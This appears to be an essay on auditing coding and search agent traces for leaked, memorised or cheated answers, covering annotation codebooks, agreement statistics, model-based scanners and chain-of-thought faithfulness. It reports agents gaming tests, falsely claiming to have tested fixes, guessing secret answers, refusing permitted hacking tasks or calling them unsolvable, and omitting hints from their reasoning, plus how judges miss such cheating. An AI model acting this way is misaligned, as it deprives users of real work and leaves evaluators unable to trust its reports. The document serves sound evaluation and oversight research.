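A provenance label records where the information behind a turn came from. The set below is an illustration and not a published standard.

| Label | Use it when the information |
|---|---|
| Supplied at the start | is in the instructions, bug report or attached documents |
| Returned by a tool | first appears in a search result, opened file or program output |
| Inferred | follows from those sources by reasoning that the annotator can write out |
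| Prior knowledge | is a specific detail with no source in the trace |
| Prompt hint | comes from a cue that isn't part of the task, such as an identifier or a worked example |
| Unclear | fits two labels equally well, or part of the trace is missing |

Each label, from "supplied at the start" to "inferred", should point to the exact place in the trace so that someone else can check it. For tool calls, *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends recording which tool the agent chose, where the arguments came from, what the tool returned and how the result affected later steps.

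The codebook also needs a separate field for whether the task allowed the agent to use the source. An agent that downloads a newer version of Django and copies the fix has used information from a tool, but that information leaks the solution.

"Prior knowledge" should cover only details that an expert could not have known while the bug report was open.

### Six turns from an invented run

Suppose a calendar program counts one day too few for events that cross the spring clock change. An agent fixes it in six turns:

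| Turn | What the agent does | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for `count_days`, a function that the bug report names | Supplied at the start |
| 2 | Opens the file that the search found | Returned by a tool |
| 3 | Runs the report's example, a three-day event, and gets two days | Supplied at the start |
| 4 | Works out that the event lasts 71 hours and that the code divides by 24 and rounds down | Inferred |
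| 5 | Rewrites the function to compare dates, and adds an option called `wall_clock` | Prior knowledge |
| 6 | Runs the visible tests, sees them pass and submits the fix | Returned by a tool |

No file, instruction or tool result contains the name `wall_clock`. But the hidden tests call the function with that option, much as the tests for django-14725 required `edit_only`, so the agent could not have passed without turn 5. Reporting only that five of the six turns had a source in the context would be misleading, so evaluators should report the decisive turn separately.

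Two careful annotators might still disagree about turn 5. One could label it "inferred" because comparing dates follows from what the agent learned in turn 4. They could settle this by splitting the turn into the date comparison, which is inferred, and the option's name, which has no source. They would then add a codebook rule that an exact name counts as inferred only if the context points to that name.

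Even then, the label "prior knowledge" is partly a guess. The annotators can see that the name has no source in the trace, but they can't tell whether the agent already knew it or made it up and happened to be right.

### Hiding the outcome

Annotators who know that an agent passed may judge its reasoning more kindly. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* reports an experiment on this kind of bias, in which 62 supervisors of trainee doctors scored diagnostic decisions in short case descriptions that ended with either a good or a bad outcome. The average score was 6.26 out of 10 after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* cites a suggestion that seniority weakens the bias, but these supervisors evidently still had it.

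Evaluators can withhold the hidden test results and the reference solution from annotators until the labels are final. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave a software engineer traces of 30 failed and 10 successful coding runs in random order, on pages that showed only the task and the steps. The engineer had to mark the first mistake in each run, if there was one, and found none in nine of the 10 successful runs and seven of the 30 failed ones.

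Some codebooks make this kind of blinding impossible. Under the guidelines in *CodeTracer* (2026), annotators look for redundant or abandoned steps in successful runs, and trace failed runs backwards from the failing test. This is sensible for debugging an agent, but differences between the labels on passed and failed runs may come from these different procedures. Annotators also mark ambiguous steps as incorrect by default. For provenance, "unclear" is a better default because it keeps doubtful cases out of the count of memorised ones.

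The trace can also show whether the agent passed, for instance when the agent runs the tests. To mark when the right answer first appeared in a search run, annotators have to know that answer. They can at least label the sources before anyone tells them whether the agent passed.

### How much agreement is enough?

At least two people should label the same turns without seeing each other's work. Suppose they decide whether each of 100 turns rests on the supplied context:

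| | B says yes | B says no |
|---|---|---|
| **A says yes** | 70 | 9 |
| **A says no** | 9 | 12 |

They agree on 82 turns. But both say yes most of the time, so they would often agree even if they labelled at random. Cohen's kappa, which *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* calls the most common measure of agreement between two raters, adjusts for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In this example, each annotator says yes to 79 turns and no to 21, so

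pₑ = 0.79 × 0.79 + 0.21 × 0.21 = 0.668

κ = (0.82 − 0.668) / (1 − 0.668) = 0.46

With only 100 turns, the 95% interval for this kappa runs from about 0.23 to 0.68. The true interval is probably wider, because turns from the same trace are not independent.

The same 82% agreement would give a kappa of 0.64 if the annotators had agreed on 41 yeses and 41 noes. A dominant label can lower kappa even when annotators mostly agree, and according to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, this effect becomes noticeable once one label covers more than about 60% of cases. For this reason, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) reports plain agreement (78%) for its labels.

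For provenance labels, the lower figure is a useful warning because evaluators care most about the rare turns with no source in the context. In the example, at least one annotator answered no for 30 turns, but both answered no for only 12 of them. Publishing the four counts would let readers see this disagreement, whichever summary figure they prefer.

### Settling disputes

Low agreement in the first round often means the codebook is vague. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), initial kappas were about 0.3 to 0.4, mainly because of ambiguous boundary cases and inconsistent readings of finer categories. Later, a second human annotator trained on separate examples and labelled a new sample without seeing the earlier labels. Kappas against those labels ranged from 0.61 to 0.79.

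Researchers often start without fixed categories. For *AgentRx* (2026), annotators wrote a short description of every failure they saw and grouped these descriptions into categories. Once new traces stopped revealing new kinds of failure, the annotators froze the definitions and relabeled the earlier traces. Without relabeling, the same label could mean different things in early and late traces.

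Repeated rounds of annotation raise agreement partly because annotators learn one another's habits. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.85, but only in the fifth round of work on a sample of 50 traces. Agreement is more convincing in a final test on traces that nobody has discussed.

Annotators can also agree because they started from the same draft labels. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), a Claude model drafted the labels, and two people then checked the evidence and made the final decisions. The shared draft may partly explain their kappas of 0.78 to 0.94. Labelling a small subset from scratch would show how much the draft affected agreement.

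### Right answers on weak grounds

In *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) present SeekBench, a set of 190 labelled traces from search agents, with more than 1,800 steps in total. Three experts labelled the traces independently over three rounds, recording what each step was for and how well it served that purpose. In a reasoning step, the agent might sum up what it had found, form a plan or identify a gap in its knowledge. A search might be new, refined, a follow-up or a repeat. The experts also judged whether the search results were clear and whether they contained enough information to answer the query.

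The team started with 12 kinds of label and dropped or merged any with a kappa below 0.5, which left eight. Human agreement on the final scheme was 0.811. Removing the hardest judgements helps produce a usable codebook, but it also raises average agreement, so the figure describes only the remaining labels.

Under the grounding rule, a reasoning step is grounded only if an explicit passage in the retrieved evidence supports every factual statement in it, including numbers, dates and words such as "first" or "only". Restating the question doesn't count.

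Shao and colleagues then used GPT-4.1-mini to label 28,493 traces. Its labels agreed with the experts' at a kappa of 0.731. The agents were an untrained Qwen2.5-7B model, the same model with worked examples in its prompt, and four agents trained by reinforcement learning. All are weak by current standards. The agent with worked examples had the highest share of grounded reasoning steps, at 27%. Search-R1, one of the trained agents, had only 8% but scored higher on the questions (39.3% against 36.0%).

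Shao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning improved answers without teaching agents to base their reasoning on evidence. This is hard to judge because their grounding rule counts a step as not grounded if it states a plan but no facts. Every agent scored below 20% on planning steps, which must be partly due to this rule. An agent that writes more plans will also get a lower overall score, however well it uses what it finds. The scores for steps that summarize evidence are more meaningful, and Search-R1 did well on those, at 63%.

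The trained agents answered correctly 31.6% of the time when they had clear and sufficient evidence, and 8.4% of the time when they had no supporting evidence. The team had already removed questions that agents could answer without searching, so the 8.4% probably includes lucky guesses and cases where the labelling model missed evidence, as well as answers recalled from memory.

One of the paper's examples shows how difficult these judgements can be. The question was who won the first Celebrity Big Brother on Britain's Channel 5. The agent found a page naming Jack Dee as the winner of the 2001 series, said it needed to work out which series the question was about, and searched further before answering "Jack Dee". Shao and colleagues call this a correct answer with completely ungrounded reasoning. But the 2001 series ran on the BBC and Channel 4, and Channel 5 first showed the programme in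 2011, when Paddy Doherty won. The agent was right to wonder which series the question was about, and the answer marked as correct appears to be wrong.

### Naming the answer too early

A narrower question is easier to label consistently. *FORT-Searcher* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked whether a search agent had named the right answer before any page it retrieved contained it. An automatic check flagged such runs. Three annotators then read 100 flagged and 100 unflagged traces in random order, without knowing which were flagged. They found that the agent had named the answer early in 89% of the flagged traces and 3% of the unflagged ones.

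Deng and colleagues used the check to compare seven sets of search questions. The share of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B's successful runs flagged for an early answer ranged from 2.1% on InfoSeek to 31.9% on OpenSeeker. If the check misses early answers in 3% of unflagged runs on InfoSeek too, it misses more of them there than it finds.

Deng and colleagues describe an early answer as a behavioural sign rather than a direct measure of what the model knew. An agent might guess a name early from the clues and then confirm it properly. The check will also miss an agent that remembers the answer but doesn't give it until a page mentions it.

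### Marking the code an agent needs

Annotators can also work from the task instead of the trace. For *ContextBench* (2026), experts marked the code a programmer would need for each of 1,136 coding tasks from 66 projects. They started from the human fix and followed its connections through the repository to the functions it calls, the classes it relies on and the surrounding code. They aimed to mark enough code for a fix and as little else as possible. The average task took an expert about 40 minutes and has about 460 marked lines in four files.

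The team checked whether the marked code was sufficient by giving it to GPT-5 without the rest of the repository. If at least one of five attempts passed the tests, a second annotator removed anything unnecessary and agreed on a final version with the first. If none passed, two more annotators marked the code from scratch, and all three annotators reconciled their versions.

Some of the tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, which weakens this check because GPT-5 may have passed them by remembering the fix, even if the experts had left out something important. A closed-book run would show how often GPT-5 passes without being given the information.

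Another possible problem is that different fixes for the same task might need different code. This seems to matter little, because when the team compared alternative working fixes for 82 tasks, the marked code overlapped by about 95% on average.

Once experts have marked the code, software can score what an agent read. Recall is the share of the marked code that the agent found, and precision is the share of the agent's code that the experts had marked. The team scored a list that each agent had to give, just before submitting, of the code it had used for its fix. These are the results by line of code for four models in the mini-SWE-agent scaffold, on a subset of 500 tasks:

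| Model | Recall | Precision | Marked code opened but not listed | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.6% | 30.1% | 17.9% | 47.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.8% | 37.4% | 19.6% | 53.0% |
| Devstral 2 | 40.4% | 48.5% | 43.5% | 40.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.3% | 52.9% | 43.1% | 36.4% |

Models with higher recall generally passed more tasks, although GPT-5 had the highest recall and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the most tasks. The pattern is weaker across scaffolds. When GPT-5 ran in five scaffolds, the simple mini-SWE-agent had the highest line-level recall but passed fewer tasks than three of the others.

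According to *ContextBench*, agents failed to use the code they opened but didn't list. The lists can't establish that, because an agent may leave out code that shaped its fix or list code that made no difference. The log is good evidence that the agent opened a file, but only an experiment can show whether the file affected the answer.

People who read traces closely face the same limit. Shen and colleagues took ten of the steps that their engineer had marked as first mistakes and restarted the agent repeatedly from just before and just after each one. For five of the ten, the agent's chance of success was no lower after the step than before it.

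The marked code is most useful for finding suspicious successes. In *Agent Retrieval Bench*, logged agent runs missed every needed file on 27% to 35% of samples. If an agent passes a task after missing every needed file, an annotator should look for another source of the answer, such as memory or a leak.

*ContextBench* includes a real trace of this kind. After reading a Django bug report, Devstral 2 wrote 107 commands in one message, along with remarks that it had found the problem and that the tests had passed. The scaffold accepts only one command per message, so it rejected them all, and the remarks about test results had no source in the trace. The model then submitted its work and said that it had tested the fix thoroughly. *ContextBench* suggests that the model may have seen the task in training, or that its training didn't prepare it for this scaffold.

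### Traces too long to read

One expert would need about 760 hours to annotate the 1,136 tasks in *ContextBench*, at 40 minutes each. *Failure as a Process* covers 1,794 traces with more than 63,000 steps, so its annotators started from a model's draft. Having a model do all the annotation takes less human time, but its labels don't always match a person's. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), a model and a human labelled 56 steps for a behaviour called grounding, and their agreement was low (a kappa of 0.11).

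Most teams therefore read a sample, and practical limits can distort it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) used a model as the annotator and had the budget for only 96 traces. A cap on length also skewed one part of the sample towards short traces. An agent has more chances to come across a leak in a long run, so a sample of short traces may make leaks look rarer than they are.

Sampling turns within a trace is even riskier. If annotators had labelled three of the calendar agent's six turns at random, they would have missed turn 5 half the time. It is safer to start from the finished fix, search the trace for the first appearance of each important detail, and read those turns in full. Annotators can then check a random sample of the remaining turns for anything the search missed.

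## Can other models audit traces reliably?

In an early study, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran nine models ten times on each of 71 hacking puzzles. This produced 6,390 traces, many of them longer than 10,000 words. If that were the average length, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 4,000 hours to read them all. AISI instead read a sample, searched the rest for keywords and had another language model check some of the messages, according to its *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*.

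Reading the traces showed that one model had refused to do the task in about 30% of its attempts, usually by typing an apology into the tool for submitting answers. It called that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. This is a serious problem with the model's score, because it might have solved many more puzzles if it had tried them.

A scanner is an automatic check on a trace. AISI's scanners had GPT-4.1 read one message at a time and decide whether it contained a particular statement, such as a claim that the task was impossible. Checking 90 traces for one statement cost about £30. Those traces had all run until the agent used up its token budget, so checking all 6,390 would probably have cost less than about £2,100. That is far cheaper than paying people for 4,000 hours of reading. However, AISI only spot-checked the results, so the scanners' error rates are unknown.

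### What the record has to contain

Kirgis and colleagues use "log analysis" to mean the systematic study of an agent's inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are everything the agent has before it acts, including the task's instructions, the scaffold's tools and settings, and any system prompt from the model's provider. The execution is the sequence of turns. The outputs are the final answer and its grading, and Kirgis and colleagues want the log to include what the grader saw, the rules it applied and its decision. An auditor checking whether an agent broke the rules needs the full instructions, because the trace may show a web search without showing whether the task allowed one.

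They argue that people draw three conclusions from a score that a pass or fail alone can't support: that the agent has the ability, that the ability will carry over to real work, and that the agent is safe to use. They say better benchmarks wouldn't make logs unnecessary, because designers can't foresee every shortcut. They answer the objection that a success by an unexpected route is still a success by saying that benchmarks are meant to predict how the agent will behave elsewhere. This answer seems right for copied fixes, since a company with a new bug has no later version of its code for the agent to copy from.

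The paper sets out four principles. The first is to decide which conclusion to test, because this determines which errors matter most. A few confirmed cases are enough to show that an agent sometimes deletes databases, so a scanner for deletions should miss as few as possible, and people can weed out the false alarms. A scanner that measures how much some behaviour affects the pass rate has to keep both misses and false alarms low. The second principle is to confirm that the log contains everything needed to test the conclusion.

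The third is for evaluators to write a rubric, a step-by-step rule for assigning labels, and compare its results with human labels on traces not used to write it. The fourth is to count how often the behaviour occurs in passed and failed runs before claiming anything about its effect. If agents cheat mainly in runs they fail, cheating can't have raised the score much.

Kirgis and colleagues tried this on τ-bench Airline, the flight-booking benchmark, with 13 models, and found that the scores were too low. They judged 25 of the 50 tasks faulty. Nine had expected answers that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Without the faulty tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent can be expected to pass five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

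That average corresponds to 10.4 tasks out of the original 50 and 10 out of the remaining 25, so the agents almost never passed a faulty task five times in a row. Very hard tasks would produce the same result as faulty ones, so whether the doubling is justified depends on whether the reviewers told the two apart. An audit for memorised or leaked answers has to start with the runs that passed, but this audit's rubric stopped as soon as it reached one, so it could not have found a fault that let agents pass wrongly.

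### From a question to a scanner

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build a scanner with Inspect Scout, an open-source program that runs scanners over large numbers of traces. Its worked example is also about refusals in hacking puzzles.

The team first asked broadly whether they could trust the evaluation's results, and collected 1,247 complete traces from four models. They then read some of the low-scoring traces and noticed agents refusing to take steps they called too dangerous. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found a few more cases but missed refusals that were worded differently. Reading the traces narrowed the team's question to one they could check with a scanner, which was whether the agent had refused the task.

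The scanner's prompt defined four categories, from an honest attempt to a persistent refusal. The team piloted it on 10 traces and then on 20. In the pilot, the model sometimes carried on with the hacking task instead of grading the trace, so the team rewrote the prompt to make the model's job clearer.

A researcher then labelled a validation set by hand. The scanner scored 0.998 on F1, a measure that combines the share of its flags that were right with the share of real refusals it found (1 is perfect). It chose the correct category out of the four 99.0% of the time. Once a scanner is validated, evaluators can run it on all the traces and use the results, for example to rerun refused tasks or compare refusal rates between models.

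These figures come from an easy case, because an agent that refuses usually says so, while an agent that remembers a fix often writes nothing about where it came from. The validation also became weaker after the first round, because the team changed a definition and then reused the same validation set. It had noticed that some agents abandoned tasks by claiming they were unsolvable, and widened the definition of an indirect refusal to include this. A fresh set of traces would have tested the new definition more fairly.

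To look for leaks in SWE-bench, an evaluator could follow the same steps to write a question such as "Did the agent open or download any code written after the bug report?" The scanner would need the date of the report and the gold patch, and it should give the number of the turn where the agent saw the newer code. Dubois and colleagues recommend asking for such references because scanners sometimes report things that are not in the trace. They also suggest reading successful runs that took suspiciously few steps. The human check should include traces that the scanner did not flag, since that is the only place to find leaks it missed. Dubois and colleagues do not say how many traces people need to label.

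### CAISI's three reviewers

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how CAISI used models to find leaks in its own evaluations. Three different models read each trace separately. Their rubric lists the known ways to cheat on the benchmark, with examples of what to count and what to ignore, and has an "other" category for anything new. The models also receive the agent's score and the intended solution, which for SWE-bench is the gold patch. They give each detection a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the relevant message numbers, and can flag cheating that led directly to the pass. CAISI reported detections with an average confidence of at least 5.

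Averaging removes some false alarms, but it can also remove a real case that only one model spots. For example, confidences of 9, 2 and 2 average 4.3, below the threshold. Asking one model several times may not help. *Catching One in Five* (2026) cites 2024 research in which GPT-4 and Claude found far fewer real errors in model responses than people did, and combining repeated answers from the same model brought no improvement.

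CAISI deliberately started with reviewer models that flagged too much. One early version flagged every internet search, and another flagged every successful solution that differed from the intended one. People read the flagged traces and tightened the rubric. CAISI found that the reviewers struggled to tell from a trace whether the agent had passed, so it began giving them the score. False alarms fell after CAISI gave the reviewers the intended solutions, and fell again after it wrote clearer rules into the agents' own prompts.

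Besides the leaks, the reviewer caught o4-mini passing five SWE-bench Verified tasks with changes that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the bugs. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. Every model CAISI checked tried at least once to guess the secret string that solves a Cybench puzzle, and none guessed correctly. People had checked the successful cases of cheating, so the main doubt is how many the reviewer missed, which CAISI does not estimate.

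Model judges can miss cheating in long traces. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to audit 1,518 Cybench traces. They read several hundred traces themselves and found that the judge did well on short ones but missed signs of cheating in those with more than 100 messages, such as a search for the answer file at step 200. The average trace in the study had about 111 messages.

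They therefore added a program that searched every trace for suspicious commands and web queries. It flagged many innocent actions, because an agent attacking a puzzle's server may legitimately send that server a command to read the answer file. The judge reconsidered each case that only the program had flagged, and a person settled the remaining disagreements. This should catch much of what the judge alone would miss. But the pipeline automatically accepted any verdict on which the judge and the program agreed, so cheating that neither detected would usually have been counted as a legitimate success. Kouremetis and colleagues did not independently measure the judge's accuracy before using it.

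AISI tested its newer scanner against cases of cheating that people had found by hand. The scanner's true miss rate is probably higher than the test showed, because the test left out cases too well hidden for people to find. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* also rules out the simplest alternative, asking the agent, because models did not reliably admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI still has people review traces for all the capability results it publishes.

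### Do models and people find the same faults?

For τ-bench Airline, Kirgis and colleagues compared their list of 25 faulty tasks with lists from two models and from a team at Amazon that had checked the same 50 tasks.

| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Flags that match the list | Share of the 25 found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's team | 24 | 20 (83%) | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 (66%) | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 (73%) | 96% |

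The models found more of the 25 tasks than the Amazon team did but also raised more false alarms. The comparison favours the models because Kirgis and colleagues started with tasks that models had flagged, then checked each question by hand. The Amazon list is a more independent test, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged all 24 tasks on it. The two human teams disagreed about nine of the 50 tasks, so some of the models' apparent errors may be mistakes by the human teams.

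OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a larger comparison, which came from checking the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro for faults. An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents with access to the code then investigated each of these several times, and a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This pipeline marked 200 tasks as broken. Five software engineers also reviewed each of the 286 tasks and marked 249 as broken. Where the pipeline had named a type of fault, the engineers' judgements overlapped with it in 74% of cases.

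The 74% might have been lower if the engineers had worked without the pipeline's analysis. They formed a first opinion from the task, its tests and the gold patch, but could consult that analysis before choosing their labels. The engineers and the pipeline differed most over tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix. This label was the engineers' most frequent choice on about 69 tasks (9.4% of the benchmark), while the pipeline chose it for about 30 (4.1%). Undercounting this fault is worrying because it lets agents pass without solving the task.

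Nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged. If a tenth of them are broken too, the engineers' figure rises from 34% of the benchmark to 40%. Reviewing a random 100 of them would have given a rough estimate of how many are broken.

OpenAI no longer recommends SWE-bench Pro, but its figures suggest where to look for illegitimate passes. The best score it cites is 80.3%, or 587 tasks. If the engineers were right, only 482 tasks are sound, so the model with that score passed at least 105 broken ones. Weak tests could explain about 69 of these. The other 36 or more must have faults that should have made them harder to pass. Some of these passes may be good guesses, as with the flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but an auditor looking for memorised or leaked answers could usefully start with them.

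Agreement can also look high when a judge is nearly useless. *AgentLTL* (2026) compares a language-model judge with a formal check of whether an agent's trace supports its answer. The two agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 traces, but a judge that rejected every answer would have agreed on 79.1%, because the formal check accepted only 20.9%. The language-model judge accepted 6.4%, and kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was only 0.09.

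The published figures don't fit the paper's explanation that the judge treats passing the formal check as necessary but not sufficient. They imply that the formal check rejected about six in ten of the answers the judge accepted, so the judge was not simply applying a stricter version of the same test. Without human labels, the figures can't show which was more accurate.

### When part of the trace is missing

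Auditors often shorten long traces before a model reads them, and some scaffolds do this automatically. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, tested whether a model that judges a full trace correctly also judges a shortened version correctly. They used seven models as judges, four sets of agent traces and four ways of prompting for a verdict. The agent's actions and the correct verdict were the same for both versions of a trace.

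The judges lost 31.0% of their correct verdicts when several tool calls in a trace were merged into a single high-level step. They lost 30.9% when the trace hid a helper agent's work and showed only the request and the result, and 20.3% when a marker replaced an early part of the trace. The marker did not describe what it replaced, so a good written summary might do less damage, though a misleading one could do more.

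When the trace had merged steps, judges that answered directly gave a wrong verdict in 15.8% of the cases they had previously judged correctly and no usable verdict in 0.7%. Judges that first had to list their evidence gave a wrong verdict in 10.6% and no usable verdict in 24.0%. The second pattern is safer for an audit because a person can read the traces that the judge could not decide, whereas nothing flags a confident wrong verdict.

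Restoring the missing material recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts and spoiled 5.2% of those that had survived. But missing evidence doesn't explain every loss. In a follow-up, Sheshanarayana and Goli asked two of the models again with the same reduced trace and recovered between 23% and 33% of the lost verdicts, so those judgements were probably unstable to begin with. The loss rates also leave out verdicts that changed from wrong to right, so they overstate the drop in overall accuracy.

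A summary can leave out the detail that reveals a leak. For example, if it describes downloading a newer version of Django as "consulted the project's code", a judge can't tell that the agent saw the fix. In the follow-up, restoring only the names of the tools and actions recovered 34% to 54% of the lost verdicts, while restoring the exact record recovered 74% to 83%. A judge that works from summaries should therefore be able to open the original turns.

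### Eighty-eight flags

Even an accurate scanner can raise more false alarms than true ones if cheating is rare. Suppose an agent passes 1,000 tasks, 50 of them illegitimately, for instance by copying a leaked fix. A scanner that catches 80% of the illegitimate passes and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would raise 40 true alarms and about 48 false ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
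| **Illegitimate passes** | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| **Legitimate passes** | 47.5 | 902.5 | 950 |
| **Total** | 87.5 | 912.5 | 1,000 |

The scanner flags about 88 passes, but only 40 (46%) are illegitimate. An evaluator who counted every flagged pass as a failure would remove more legitimate passes than illegitimate ones. The flag rate of 8.75% is well above the true rate of 5%. AISI describes the cheating rates from its scanner as lower bounds because the scanner may miss cases, but an unchecked flag rate is a lower bound only if the scanner misses more illegitimate passes than it wrongly flags legitimate ones.

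Evaluators can correct the rate if they know how often the scanner errs. Its sensitivity is the share of illegitimate passes that it flags, here 0.80. Its specificity is the share of legitimate passes that it leaves alone, here 0.95. The flags are a mixture of true and false ones:

flag rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

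In the example, this is (0.0875 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0375 / 0.75, or 5%. Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges and estimates the two error rates from traces that people have labelled. Anthropic's memorisation detector needs the same correction, written here with rates instead of counts.

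The correction estimates the share of passes that are illegitimate but doesn't identify them. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out that it also fails when the scanner flags legitimate and illegitimate passes equally often, because the denominator is then zero. For a scanner that is better than chance, the estimate is negative if the flag rate is lower than the assumed false-alarm rate.

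For rare faults, the estimated true rate depends heavily on the scanner's specificity. An evaluator who assumed a specificity of 0.95 when it was really 0.92 would interpret the same 8.75% flag rate as a true rate of 5% instead of 1%. If people estimate the scanner's error rates by labelling 100 illegitimate and 100 legitimate passes from other runs, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from zero to about 11%. With 500 legitimate passes, it narrows to roughly 2% to 8%. More illegitimate examples would hardly help, because sensitivity contributes little to the uncertainty.

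Published calibrations can be smaller than this. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the correction for a GPT-5.4 classifier that decided whether pairs of comments from scientific peer reviews were similar. The classifier's specificity was 0.968, but this estimate is based on three errors in 94 pairs, so the real false alarm rate could be from about 1% to 9%. That uncertainty might be acceptable when measuring something common, but for a fault in 5% of passes, it would leave the fault's true rate almost undetermined.

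Reading all the flagged passes avoids most of this uncertainty. In the example, a person would read about 88 traces and confirm 40. Dividing 40 by the sensitivity of 0.80 gives the correct total of 50, whatever the specificity. But the evaluator still has to know the sensitivity, and a small sample of unflagged traces is a poor way to estimate it. Only 10 of the 912 unflagged passes are illegitimate, so a random sample of 100 would contain none of them about a third of the time. Planting known cases is more efficient, for example by running agents with a leak left open and counting how many of the resulting copies the scanner finds.

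The correction also assumes that the scanner makes errors at the same rate on every trace. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using one set of error rates for several models can bias comparisons between them. Suppose two agents both have 5% illegitimate passes, but the scanner catches 80% of the first agent's cases and only 40% of the second's, because the second writes longer traces. Correcting both figures with the first agent's error rates gives 5% for the first agent and 2.3% for the second. An evaluator would wrongly conclude that the second agent cheated about half as often.

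## Does a trace show what caused the answer?

Even a perfect auditor could report only what the trace contains. A trace shows which files the agent opened, what it wrote and which commands it ran. It doesn't show whether the agent passed because of those files, since the same trace can fit several causes. For example, a coding agent can read Django's login function and then write the two-line fix from memory. A search agent can know the name of the television series from the start and search only to confirm it.

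A trace can at least rule out some causes, since an agent can't have used a page it never opened. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) cites work by Roh and Han, who found from logs that search agents often answer without reading the passages they retrieved.

The evaluator also has to specify which part of an action to explain. In an example from *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026), an agent's choice of tool comes from a policy, while the reservation number it gives the tool comes from a separate source.

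### When either source would be enough

An outcome is overdetermined when it has two causes and either would have been enough alone. Suppose the agent remembers the name of the series and also opens a page that gives it. The agent would still answer correctly if the evaluator removed only the page, or could erase only the memory, so removing one source at a time would suggest that neither mattered.

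Two parts of the context can overlap in the same way. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) describes an agent that had to name the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor, Linda Lingle. At its first step, the agent read that she was the state's first Republican governor since 1962. A later passage about her party was real evidence, but deleting it changed nothing because the agent already had the fact. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, two outputs of a single tool call hold the same correct value in different forms, so an agent that ignores one can take the value from the other.

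When memory and context would give the same answer, a counterfactual edit can separate their effects by making them disagree. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) does this with questions that an agent answers correctly without a tool. The researchers change only the part of the tool's result that bears on the answer, and count how often the agent's answer changes. Deleting the result would reveal little for these questions, because the agent can answer from memory. However, an agent that follows the tool when it conflicts with memory may not have needed the tool when the two agreed.

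*From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested ten combinations of model and scaffold and found that agents sometimes kept acting after the researchers withheld the decisive evidence. The agents reacted more to a conflicting claim from the person making the request than to missing evidence alone. The paper describes its results as measuring "observable support rather than internal reliance", and a trace can likewise show only observable support.

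### What the written reasoning leaves out

These checks are needed largely because agents don't reliably write down where their answers came from. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it describes what produced the answer. To test this, they add a possible cause, usually a hint in the prompt that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers can check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

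*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 answers that such hints had influenced. The answers came from open-weight reasoning models, which write out their thinking before giving a final answer.

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking and final answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Thinking only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Final answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

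The final answer did not mention the hint in 67% of these cases, and in 12% neither the thinking nor the final answer mentioned it. This fits OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which argues that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs.

However, the 88% figure for mentions in the thinking probably overstates how often the models disclosed the hint's influence. The researchers searched for keywords, so they could have counted a mention even when a model wrote that it would ignore the hint and then followed it. The table also leaves out answers that the hint did not influence. If models mention the hint just as often in those cases, an auditor can't use a mention to tell whether the hint mattered.

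The rate also varies. *Lie to Me* (2026) found large differences between model families, and every family acknowledged hints that applied social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking rules. An auditor therefore can't apply one correction to every model. Memory may be even harder to detect, because a model that recalls a fix has no text in the prompt to refer to. GPT-5.2 did write that it remembered the `edit_only` parameter, but it could have used the name without comment.

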